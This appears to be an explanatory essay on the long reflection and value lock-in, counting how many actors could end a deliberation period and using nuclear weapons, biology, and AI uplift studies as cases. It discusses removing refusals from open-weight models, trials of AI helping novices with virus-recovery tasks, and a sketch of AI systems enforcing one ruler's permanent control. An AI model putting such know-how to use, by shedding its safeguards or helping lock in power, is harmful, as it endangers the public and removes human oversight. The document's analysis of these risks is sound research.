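# How Many Actors Could Lock In Values as Technology Gets Cheaper

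## What a deliberation period is and how one actor could end it

A deliberation period is a time when humanity stays safe and postpones irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. The best-known version is the long reflection, an idea of the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They think people may soon gain the means to settle the course of civilization for millions of years, and that nobody should use those means until humanity has a much better idea of what it wants. The plan fails if even one actor able to end the period does so. The number of states, firms, groups and individuals with that power therefore matters, and powerful technology tends to reach more of them as it gets cheaper.

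### The long reflection

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview from March 2020, Ord divides humanity's strategy into three phases. Humanity first reaches what he calls existential security, then holds the long reflection, and only then works to realize its potential. Reaching security is like putting out the fires in a house and installing alarms and sprinklers before deciding what to do with it. The risk has to be very low or keep falling, though it need not be zero. *What is existential security?*, a collection of Ord's passages on the subject, includes his example of a steady 1% risk of catastrophe per century, which would leave humanity only another hundred centuries on average.

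The case for waiting rests on the likelihood of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several of MacAskill's early statements of this argument. Aristotle was clever and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and people today probably hold some views that are just as bad without knowing which ones. MacAskill compares waiting to choosing a career, which a person would normally think about for at least a few minutes before committing. For a civilization that may last billions of years, he reckons the equivalent is about ten thousand years, and he pictures ten billion people spending that time on the question. In another interview he suggests a million years. Ord guesses centuries or more.

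A long pause would forfeit little of the universe that people could otherwise reach. Distant galaxies recede beyond reach every year, but *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book on the risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, a million-year pause would forfeit about 0.02%.

Ordinary life would go on during the long reflection. Ord compares the period with the Renaissance, and in a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books he describes a public conversation that people could join or ignore. A few large decisions would have to wait, such as how to govern many planets or whether to let human beings alter their own nature in diverging ways. Before making one of them, humanity would need enough confidence in the general direction, but not a complete theory of value. MacAskill adds the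 decision to tell a very capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it, which might tempt people in a hurry. He calls this reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have correct answers.

MacAskill has since generalized the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which treats the long reflection as one possible form of a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. His provisional list of such a society's features includes keeping many futures open and being stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These two features are in tension because society must lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. He would also want to keep any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps even through international limits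 on a country's population.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, thinks the long reflection is far too demanding. He argues that many small choices, correlated across people and years, add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could reverse without unacceptable losses. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government, and the arrangement might never end if a small group could veto ending it. This objection has some merit. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that competition produced some of the largest changes in history, including the rise of agriculture, without anybody choosing them. In principle, a world government, strong coordination among many states or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop such competition, and Assadi finds it hard to see what else could. But the long reflection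 as Ord describes it only has to prevent bold, irreversible acts, not all gradual change, and for that Ord proposes the bare minimum of binding international rules.

Two other objections are harder to set aside. EA Forum's *Long reflection* records the complaint that reaching safety would itself require irreversible decisions, such as those about global governance or space settlement, that the reflection was meant to postpone. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) worries that a world without growth or rivalry would get worse at thinking, because commerce and war have historically rewarded people who understood how things work. Larks would prefer to reflect while the economy grows and people expand into space. Both objections bear on whether a deliberation period is wise or coherent, but knowing who could end one remains just as important.

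### What counts as lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in for any important feature of the long-run future. Such a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations run their course.

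Global value lock-in is the lock-in of what powerful actors value. Before the event, they might come to hold any of many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This need not last forever; millions of years are enough, provided it makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

Human extinction clearly meets the general definition, since a future that could have gone in countless directions now has no people in it. Uncoordinated dispersal into space also meets it, though less obviously. Suppose many independent groups send settlers in different directions, and coordination among them becomes permanently impossible. The settlers may have very different values, so the range of values need not have narrowed, but humanity's inability to act together is locked in. The result for a deliberation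 period is much the same, because if the people who stayed behind concluded after a thousand years that most of the galaxy should remain empty, nobody could carry out that conclusion.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what will probably happen, while Ord's earlier definition depends on what people are able to change. They prefer probabilities because ability depends on whose options one counts. A dictator, for example, could reverse course tomorrow but may be certain never to want to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows and treats such cases as central, though he concedes that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge an odd consequence of their definition, which is that a society would also have locked in its values if it reflected for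 ten thousand years, reached conclusions it had good reason to trust and became very unlikely to abandon them. A deliberation period therefore has to guard against lock-in that happens before the thinking is done.

### Destroying, ruling, or taking a step nobody can undo

A capable actor is a state, firm, group, individual or AI system that could end a deliberation period by its own decision. A defector is a capable actor that does so against the common rule. A capable actor seems to have three ways to end the period: destroy civilization, take power over everyone, or take some step that the others cannot undo.

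Destruction requires the least follow-up, because whoever causes extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers, does not have to govern or even survive. In the interview with Fitch, Ord says humanity gained the power to do this to itself with the atomic bomb, and he expects engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human goals to add to the danger over the next hundred years. Either outcome would still be hard to cause. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, and civilization there carried on. The survivors of an attack that did comparable damage today might still resume the deliberation where it stopped.

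Taking power has so far been a poor way to lock in values, because regimes fall. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that sufficiently capable AI would weaken the usual causes of collapse, such as invasion, rebellion and the death of leaders, so an institution with uncontested military and economic superiority could probably keep it. MacAskill describes how a ruler might do this. The ruler trains an AI system to treat a particular constitution as its goal, gives it authority over the machines that do the policing and fighting, and stores copies of it in many places. Someone periodically reloads the original copy to check whether its successors have drifted. The ruler doesn't need all of this in place at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those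 twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this process lock-in escape velocity.

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that values would stay fixed for so long. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, but their values change greatly, and software degrades over time. He adds that a central authority strong enough to protect a long reflection could itself lock values in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves are less certain about preventing values from drifting than about storing information or holding off rivals. But a regime could end a deliberation period without keeping its values fixed for that long. If it silenced debate for three centuries and remade the population in that time, the period would be over even if the regime's ideology later changed. A dictator might also choose to reflect at length or give power back, as MacAskill allows, but then everyone's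 future would depend on one person's character, and he thinks the people likely to win such a position are unusually likely to be cruel.

Settling space is the standard example of an irreversible step that doesn't require killing or ruling anyone. MacAskill argues that if a star system is much easier to defend than to seize, whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely, so a group that set out early would decide the distribution of nearly everything while the others were still talking. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. In a single minute the Sun gives off tens of millions of times the energy that humanity uses in a year, so only a civilization that had already surrounded much of the Sun with collectors could easily spare that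 much. A group content with a few hundred stars would need far less energy, but nobody can do this now. The argument also depends on the guess that defence is much easier, because the step would be reversible if latecomers could dislodge the first settlers.

Creating new minds may be another step of this kind. MacAskill expects that people will eventually choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. Someone who created a very large population of minds with fixed convictions would change who takes part in the deliberation, and the rest of humanity could hardly reverse that without doing something terrible.

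### How AI models are made and passed on

AI could help an actor along any of these routes, and how many actors it helps depends partly on how developers build and distribute it. A present-day AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a relatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out roughly random. During training, computers feed the model examples, mostly text, compare its output with what actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training the largest models takes trillions of words and many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of task, a stage called post-training. According to heise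 online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training.

Running a finished model is called inference. The computer uses the model's weights, without changing them, to calculate an answer to a request. Each answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training cost, although the cost of millions of answers a day adds up. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore gets the result of the training without paying for it.

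Many leading companies keep their best weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. Open weights are published by their developer, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them, for example by training away the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

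Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all human work and changes the economy at least as much as industrialization did. Having such a model would not be enough to end a deliberation period, because an actor's power would also depend on how many copies it could run. A group that could afford to run ten copies would gain the equivalent of ten tireless experts, while a government with the chips and power stations to run a hundred million would gain something closer to a second country's workforce.

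### A rule that everyone has to keep

In July 2020 a reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could stop people from taking momentous steps on their own during a long reflection. The reader thought a totalitarian world government could do it, but assumed that supporters of the idea had another method in mind. MichaelA replied that nobody seemed to have a detailed answer, but that humanity would probably have found part of one in the course of getting existential risks under control.

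A rule against lock-in has to hold for every capable actor. It fails if one company breaks it, even if all the world's governments follow it. Hanson quotes Ord as describing a light set of rules that would restrain actors in one or two countries. Such rules could plausibly work if only a few actors had the power to lock in values and everyone knew who they were. If thousands of scattered, hard-to-identify groups had that power, light rules could not restrain them, and enforcement would start to require something like the world government that Hanson warns about. Much therefore depends on how many actors could end a deliberation period on their own, and whether that number is growing as technology gets cheaper. Neither Ord nor MacAskill gives a number.

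## What makes an actor capable, tested on nuclear weapons and biology

A count of actors capable of ending a deliberation period should include only those that have, or could get, all the necessary means: knowledge, materials, an organization able to do the work, and a way to deliver the result on a large enough scale. Someone who knows how an atomic bomb works but has no uranium, for example, cannot build one. The scale required depends on the route the actor takes and, for some routes, on how strong everyone else is.

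### All the means at once

Sotos (2018) uses a similar test in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, a mathematical model of how long civilizations survive. He counts an actor only if it has the "full stack", meaning that it can make or obtain a weapon and also deliver enough of it to end civilization. He includes actors that could acquire these means as well as those that already have them, which is the right choice for a long deliberation period. A state that needs two years to build a weapon has ample time to do so in a deliberation lasting ten thousand years, so it belongs in the count unless others would notice the work and stop it.

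The number of capable actors therefore cannot exceed the number that have the scarcest of the means. Suppose a million actors know how to make some weapon, ten thousand could get the materials, five hundred could organize the work, and three could deliver enough of the product. Then at most three actors are capable. Even if everyone on Earth had the knowledge, the limit would still be three, but cheaper delivery could raise it to five hundred.

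Chances of success work in much the same way. If a plan has four steps and an actor has an independent one in ten chance of completing each, it has a one in ten thousand chance of completing all four. Help that makes one step certain raises that chance to one in a thousand. Help with a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, apply this reasoning to biological attacks. In their model, more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, and weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. A strong actor is still more likely to be behind any given attack, because a modest advantage at each step multiplies into a very large one over the whole chain. But if technology removes some of the steps, they find that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty,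 the hardest one does the most to limit who succeeds.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a well-run laboratory tends to be good at most of what it does, and a rich group can hire people with the skills it lacks. A technology that helped with several steps at once, as AI might, could therefore increase the number of capable actors much faster than one that made a single step cheaper.

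### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a level of capability that is enough whatever anyone else has. If a group could release a disease that nobody was able to contain, it would meet such a threshold even if its rivals had ten times as many laboratories. A relative threshold is a level that is enough only if it exceeds what rivals have. An army of a hundred thousand riflemen could have conquered a good part of the world in 1500, but today it would struggle to take one medium-sized country.

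Destroying civilization mostly involves a fixed threshold, meaning one that rivals cannot raise by building more weapons of their own. They can still raise it by building defences. Sotos expects that his own count would fall markedly if people developed good defensive technology and had it ready. A pathogen that would overwhelm the world's hospitals today might do little harm in a world with fast vaccines and clean indoor air.

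Whether an actor counts as capable also depends on how much destruction it must be able to cause, and fewer actors qualify as that threshold rises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output that lasts over a decade. Sotos sets it higher, at the end of a civilization's ability to communicate across interstellar distances. Even Sotos's threshold may be too low when the concern is a deliberation period, since survivors might resume deliberating.

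The threshold for taking power over everyone is relative, because an actor has to be stronger than all the others together. At most one actor can meet it at any one time, however cheap technology becomes. Cheaper technology can change which actor that is. It can also make it easier for a small faction to capture the government or company that meets the threshold. To do so, the faction has to overcome only that organization's defenders.

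Settling space has both a fixed threshold and a relative one. Launching the spacecraft takes a certain amount of energy and engineering, regardless of what other actors have, but those actors might stop the launch or send faster craft. If MacAskill is right that a settled star system is much easier to defend than to seize, relative strength matters a great deal before the first settlers arrive and little afterwards. Creating a huge population of artificial minds also has both thresholds, since the creator must be able to pay for the computing and be secretive or strong enough that nobody switches the machines off.

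### Nuclear weapons

Asked in March 1963 whether there was still any real hope of a nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier, gloomier estimate, in which he expected 10, 15 or 20 nations to have a nuclear capacity by the end of the presidential term in 1964.

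At the end of 1964 there were five nuclear-armed states. India tested a device in 1974, and by then Israel had probably built weapons without announcing them. Now, more than sixty years after the forecast, there are nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

Kennedy was forecasting what would happen if the test-ban talks failed, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Much of the difference between 25 and nine is therefore due to policy, and it does not show that bombs were harder to build than he thought.

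Many more countries could build nuclear weapons than have them. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more had the know-how. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium for civilian reactors, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Know-how alone is not enough, and some of those 40 countries would need many years and a great deal of foreign equipment. But several rich countries with nuclear industries lack weapons mainly because they have decided not to build them. A deliberation period that relied on such decisions would need every new government to uphold them.

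The explosive material for nuclear weapons has stayed scarce, although Sotos notes that designs are comparatively well known. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which Bostrom describes as very difficult and expensive to produce. The plants that make them are large, need specialized parts and are hard to hide from inspectors, so governments can often find a weapons programme years before it succeeds. No non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. Physics might have turned out otherwise, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials.

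Having a bomb also doesn't make an actor capable of ending civilization. Sotos puts the number of actors who could do that with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026 and that these two countries had almost 86% of them. The other seven nuclear-armed countries had about 1,700, including some 620 in China. Nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert are American or Russian. Kennedy made a similar distinction between a first bomb and a superpower's arsenal. He said a newcomer that tested 10 or 15 times might have a weapon two or three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which would be dreadful enough but not nearly as powerful as the megaton weapons of the day.

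A tenth nuclear state that wanted to join the leading pair would have to make hundreds of warheads and build missiles, submarines or bombers that could reach targets across the world. This is hard even for countries that have done it before. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than first projected. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed.

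Sotos's figure of two is a judgment, not the result of a model of what a war would do. China would be a plausible third under Bostrom's lower bar. A deliberation period seems to need a higher bar, which even a full exchange between the United States and Russia might not meet if enough people survived to rebuild. Perhaps forty countries have the know-how to build nuclear weapons, nine have the weapons, and about two could plausibly bring civilization down with them. Counting every country with the know-how as a capable actor would overstate the number by a factor of twenty.

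### Cheap DNA and the people who can use it

Biology looks more likely than nuclear weapons to produce a large number of capable actors. Pathogens spread by themselves, so an attacker would not need an arsenal, and two of the field's basic tools have become much cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The price of DNA made to order by specialist companies fell from several dollars per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents.

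As far as anyone knows, no group has killed large numbers of people with an engineered pathogen in that time. This is weak evidence that the means are still scarce, because very few people want to do this, but it does suggest that the price of DNA was never the main obstacle.

Skill is a better candidate. Sotos estimated how many people have the relevant skills by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on at least five papers, and used the smaller figure as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit some future civilization-ending technique. That figure may be too high because some authors publish under more than one name, or too low because many skilled people never publish. More seriously, the proxy doesn't meet Sotos's own test, because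 five papers are good evidence of knowledge and access to a laboratory but very little evidence that someone could make a weapon and deliver it.

People who doubt that biological weapons will spread often point to tacit knowledge, know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and a whole protocol in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Basic skills are also common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

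Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills. That may well be right for reproducing an existing pathogen, but known pathogens have rarely ended civilizations, and even the Black Death did not. An actor that wanted to end a deliberation period for good would probably need something considerably worse than nature has produced. Designing it and checking that it worked would require the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues agree is hard to acquire. Far more people may therefore be able to start a deadly outbreak than to end civilization, much as with nuclear weapons.

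### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known private group to have tried biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had a lot of money, several years and members with scientific training. The gas attack killed more than a dozen people, but as far as investigators could tell, the cult's biological attacks killed nobody.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* explains this failure, and the disappointing results of several state programmes, largely by how the work was organized. Her cases, as summarized in a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, include the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum. The people in one phase of a weapon's development need to work closely with those in the next, because much of what they know is in their heads. Secrecy keeps colleagues apart and forces managers to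 take results on trust from subordinates who may be wrong or dishonest. The reviewer had not checked the facts of the cases but was inclined to accept the book's conclusions.

These programmes failed by a military standard. An army wants a weapon that it can store, aim and keep away from its own soldiers. Someone who wanted to destroy civilization would not care about most of that and might prefer a disease that nobody could control, so some of the barriers that stopped governments would matter less to them. But a private group would need more secrecy because, unlike a state programme, it has to hide from its own country's police.

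### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

Large language models might supply some of the expertise that Aum lacked. Researchers measure this as uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with the internet alone.

Early paper-based trials found little benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main ones (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In a randomized exercise from 2024, 15 teams planned attacks with or without AI, and the AI made no significant difference. A trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts the same year also found no significant difference. Newer models have done much better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing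 a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices a set of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four comparable task sets. The AI models often did even better on their own.

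In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest trial of AI assistance with physical experiments. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks, with no training except in safety. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

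The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which involved the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and on average got further through the intermediate steps of every task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

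Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, against 12% of the others, but few people in either group did. With so few finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their pooled estimate still makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

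Among the near-beginners who had no AI, one in fifteen completed the central tasks after two months of half days with only the internet and a good laboratory. Even that small share of a very large population is a lot of people. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, that specialists had disagreed widely about this baseline. However, the tasks were easier than the work a real attack would require. Hong and colleagues simplified some of them, did not ask anyone to join the steps into a single project, and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

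Researchers now disagree about what held the AI group back. The DNA task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to use, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group who asked for materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the original analysis suggested, and bad advice from the models was a common cause of the earlier errors.

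Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A repeat of the trial with today's models would probably find more uplift than the original. The gain would probably be smaller than on computer-based tasks, since steady hands and sterile technique still take practice. AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks and those who used the model more did better, but its report gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success.

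These trials may also test the wrong people. According to the same review, users with some university training in biology, of whom there are a great many, may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Righetti notes that testing whether AI helps teams of experts to design something new would be much harder than testing novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to score. Newer evidence on novices is also thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial that compared its model with a rival's, Kimi K3, for planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection says that its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. Comparing a model with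 a rival's also doesn't measure the help the rival already gives, so each new model could pass such a test while the help available to everyone kept growing.

Even a large effect on laboratory skill would not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is roughly what one would expect if laboratory skill is one of several steps and the others stay hard. However, the forecast covers outbreaks of any size, so it is weak evidence about the end of civilization.

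### When money is not the obstacle

The history of ordinary weapons also shows that a technology can stay scarce after its price falls. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organizational change, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but fit more easily into existing armed forces. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet many violent groups never took it up. Horowitz finds that older groups with settled ways of operating, such as the Provisional IRA, were less likely to adopt it than younger ones.

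Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the related argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's newest battleships within a few years because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. A modern stealth fighter has so many closely interacting parts that a country can steal much of the design and still be unable to build an equal. It lacks the knowledge that thousands of engineers and suppliers have gained by solving particular problems together over decades. Cheaper components do little to provide that knowledge.

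Both arguments are strongest for relative thresholds. A country that wants to win an air war needs fighter jets nearly as good as the best in the world, whereas an actor facing a fixed threshold needs only a weapon that is good enough. Very few countries can build the most advanced military aircraft, but cheap drones have spread to armies and militias around the world, and both sides in Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers. If a cheap, simple weapon were ever enough to end a deliberation period, the difficulty of building fighter jets would not stop an actor from ending it.

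AI might also make a group easier to organize. Aum had to find competent, willing scientists, keep them loyal, and stop them from talking. A group that could run its own AI models would need fewer people, and any information available to one model could be shared with the others. How far this would go is unclear, since nobody has tested it for anything like a weapons programme. But the arguments of Horowitz, Gilli and Gilli depend on the difficulty of getting many people to work together, so they would be much weaker if the work no longer took many people.

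### Which costs have to fall

If bomb designs became easier to obtain, the number of nuclear-armed actors would hardly change, because designs are already less scarce than fissile material. A cheap, easily hidden way to enrich uranium could raise that number from nine towards forty or more, perhaps including groups that are not states. Few of them could end civilization, however, unless it also became much cheaper to make hundreds of warheads and deliver them around the world.

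In biology, the prices of reading and writing DNA have already fallen so far that further cuts would add few capable actors. AI is now making planning and expert advice cheaper. The number of capable actors would rise much more if the physical work also became cheaper, for instance through automated laboratories directed by an AI model. The review of AI and biosecurity describes early systems that plan and carry out experiments this way. An actor would still have to design a pathogen bad enough to end civilization, and do it without being caught. Delivery is the main obstacle with nuclear weapons, but it would be a much smaller obstacle here because the disease would spread mostly on its own.

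If the means of conquest get cheaper by the same amount for everyone, that may not change which actors are stronger than others. A weaker actor gains on the leader only if its costs fall faster than the leader's, it can copy what the leader has already paid for, or it can take over the leader's organization.

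## Why the risk rises with the number of capable actors

Each capable actor may be very unlikely to end a deliberation period in any given year, but these small chances add up across actors and years.

### How small chances add up

Sotos models this with two numbers. E is the number of actors able to end civilization, and P is each actor's probability of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilization survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). When P is small, this is almost the same as e^(−EPy), the formula for radioactive decay. It falls to one half when EPy reaches about 0.7, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years.

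If two actors each have a one in a thousand chance of acting per year, the median time until one of them acts is about 350 years. Sotos's proxy for the number of capable actors in biology is the 179,765 people with at least five papers on genetic techniques. If each of them has a one in a million chance per year, the median falls to about four years. It falls because there are about ninety thousand times as many actors, which more than offsets each being a thousand times less likely to act.

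Both figures are hypothetical, not forecasts. The four years assume that some new technique has given everyone with such a publication record the power to end civilization. If they had all had that power since 2015, at those odds, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of surviving until now. P is also a guess. If it is one in ten million, the median is 39 years, and if it is one in a hundred million, the median is nearly 390. This is how Sotos can arrive at decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions about people's motives.

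The result depends heavily on whether "one in a million" refers to a year or a lifetime. Sotos's P is a yearly chance, so about one researcher in 33,000 would do it over a thirty-year career. If instead one researcher in a million would ever do it, and a new generation replaces the old one every thirty years, the median rises from four years to about a century.

A deliberation period needs much better than even odds of running its full length. The table gives the highest yearly chance of defection per actor at which the period would still have a 90% chance of doing so.

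| Capable actors | 300-year period | 10,000-year period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 95 million |
| 179,765 | 1 in 510 million | 1 in 17 billion |

Two governments might manage one in 5,700, although no government has existed long enough to show it. It is hard to imagine any way of selecting or educating 180,000 people that would achieve one in 17 billion. With that many capable actors, somebody would have to take the power away from most of them or reliably stop their attempts.

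Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had used a similar argument to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. Cooper argues that any species with computers good enough for building rockets will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos makes the same connection and adds that half of the remaining civilizations fail in each median lifetime, so only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 lifetimes. The explanation works only if practically every civilization fails this way, which is a very strong claim, but the danger to a deliberation period on Earth doesn't depend on it.

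### People who would act at any cost

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that a nuclear bomb can be made with only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists wonder what it is hiding, and some of them work out how to make the bomb. Nobody can remove all the world's glass and batteries either, and eventually hundreds of people each destroy a city.

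None of these people could have destroyed civilization alone, since making hundreds of bombs and carrying them unnoticed to hundreds of cities would still be very hard. A strict count of capable actors would therefore be zero even in a world about to collapse. The count works best for weapons that could destroy civilization with a single use.

Bostrom calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if doing so badly harmed them, the "apocalyptic residual". They might act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people today. A technology creates what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would almost certainly devastate civilization with it.

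The more damage a single use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of such people, would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating the world with a future technology would take one willing person, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the number required lies between the old size and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty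 spans three to six orders, the chance of that is 5% to 10%.

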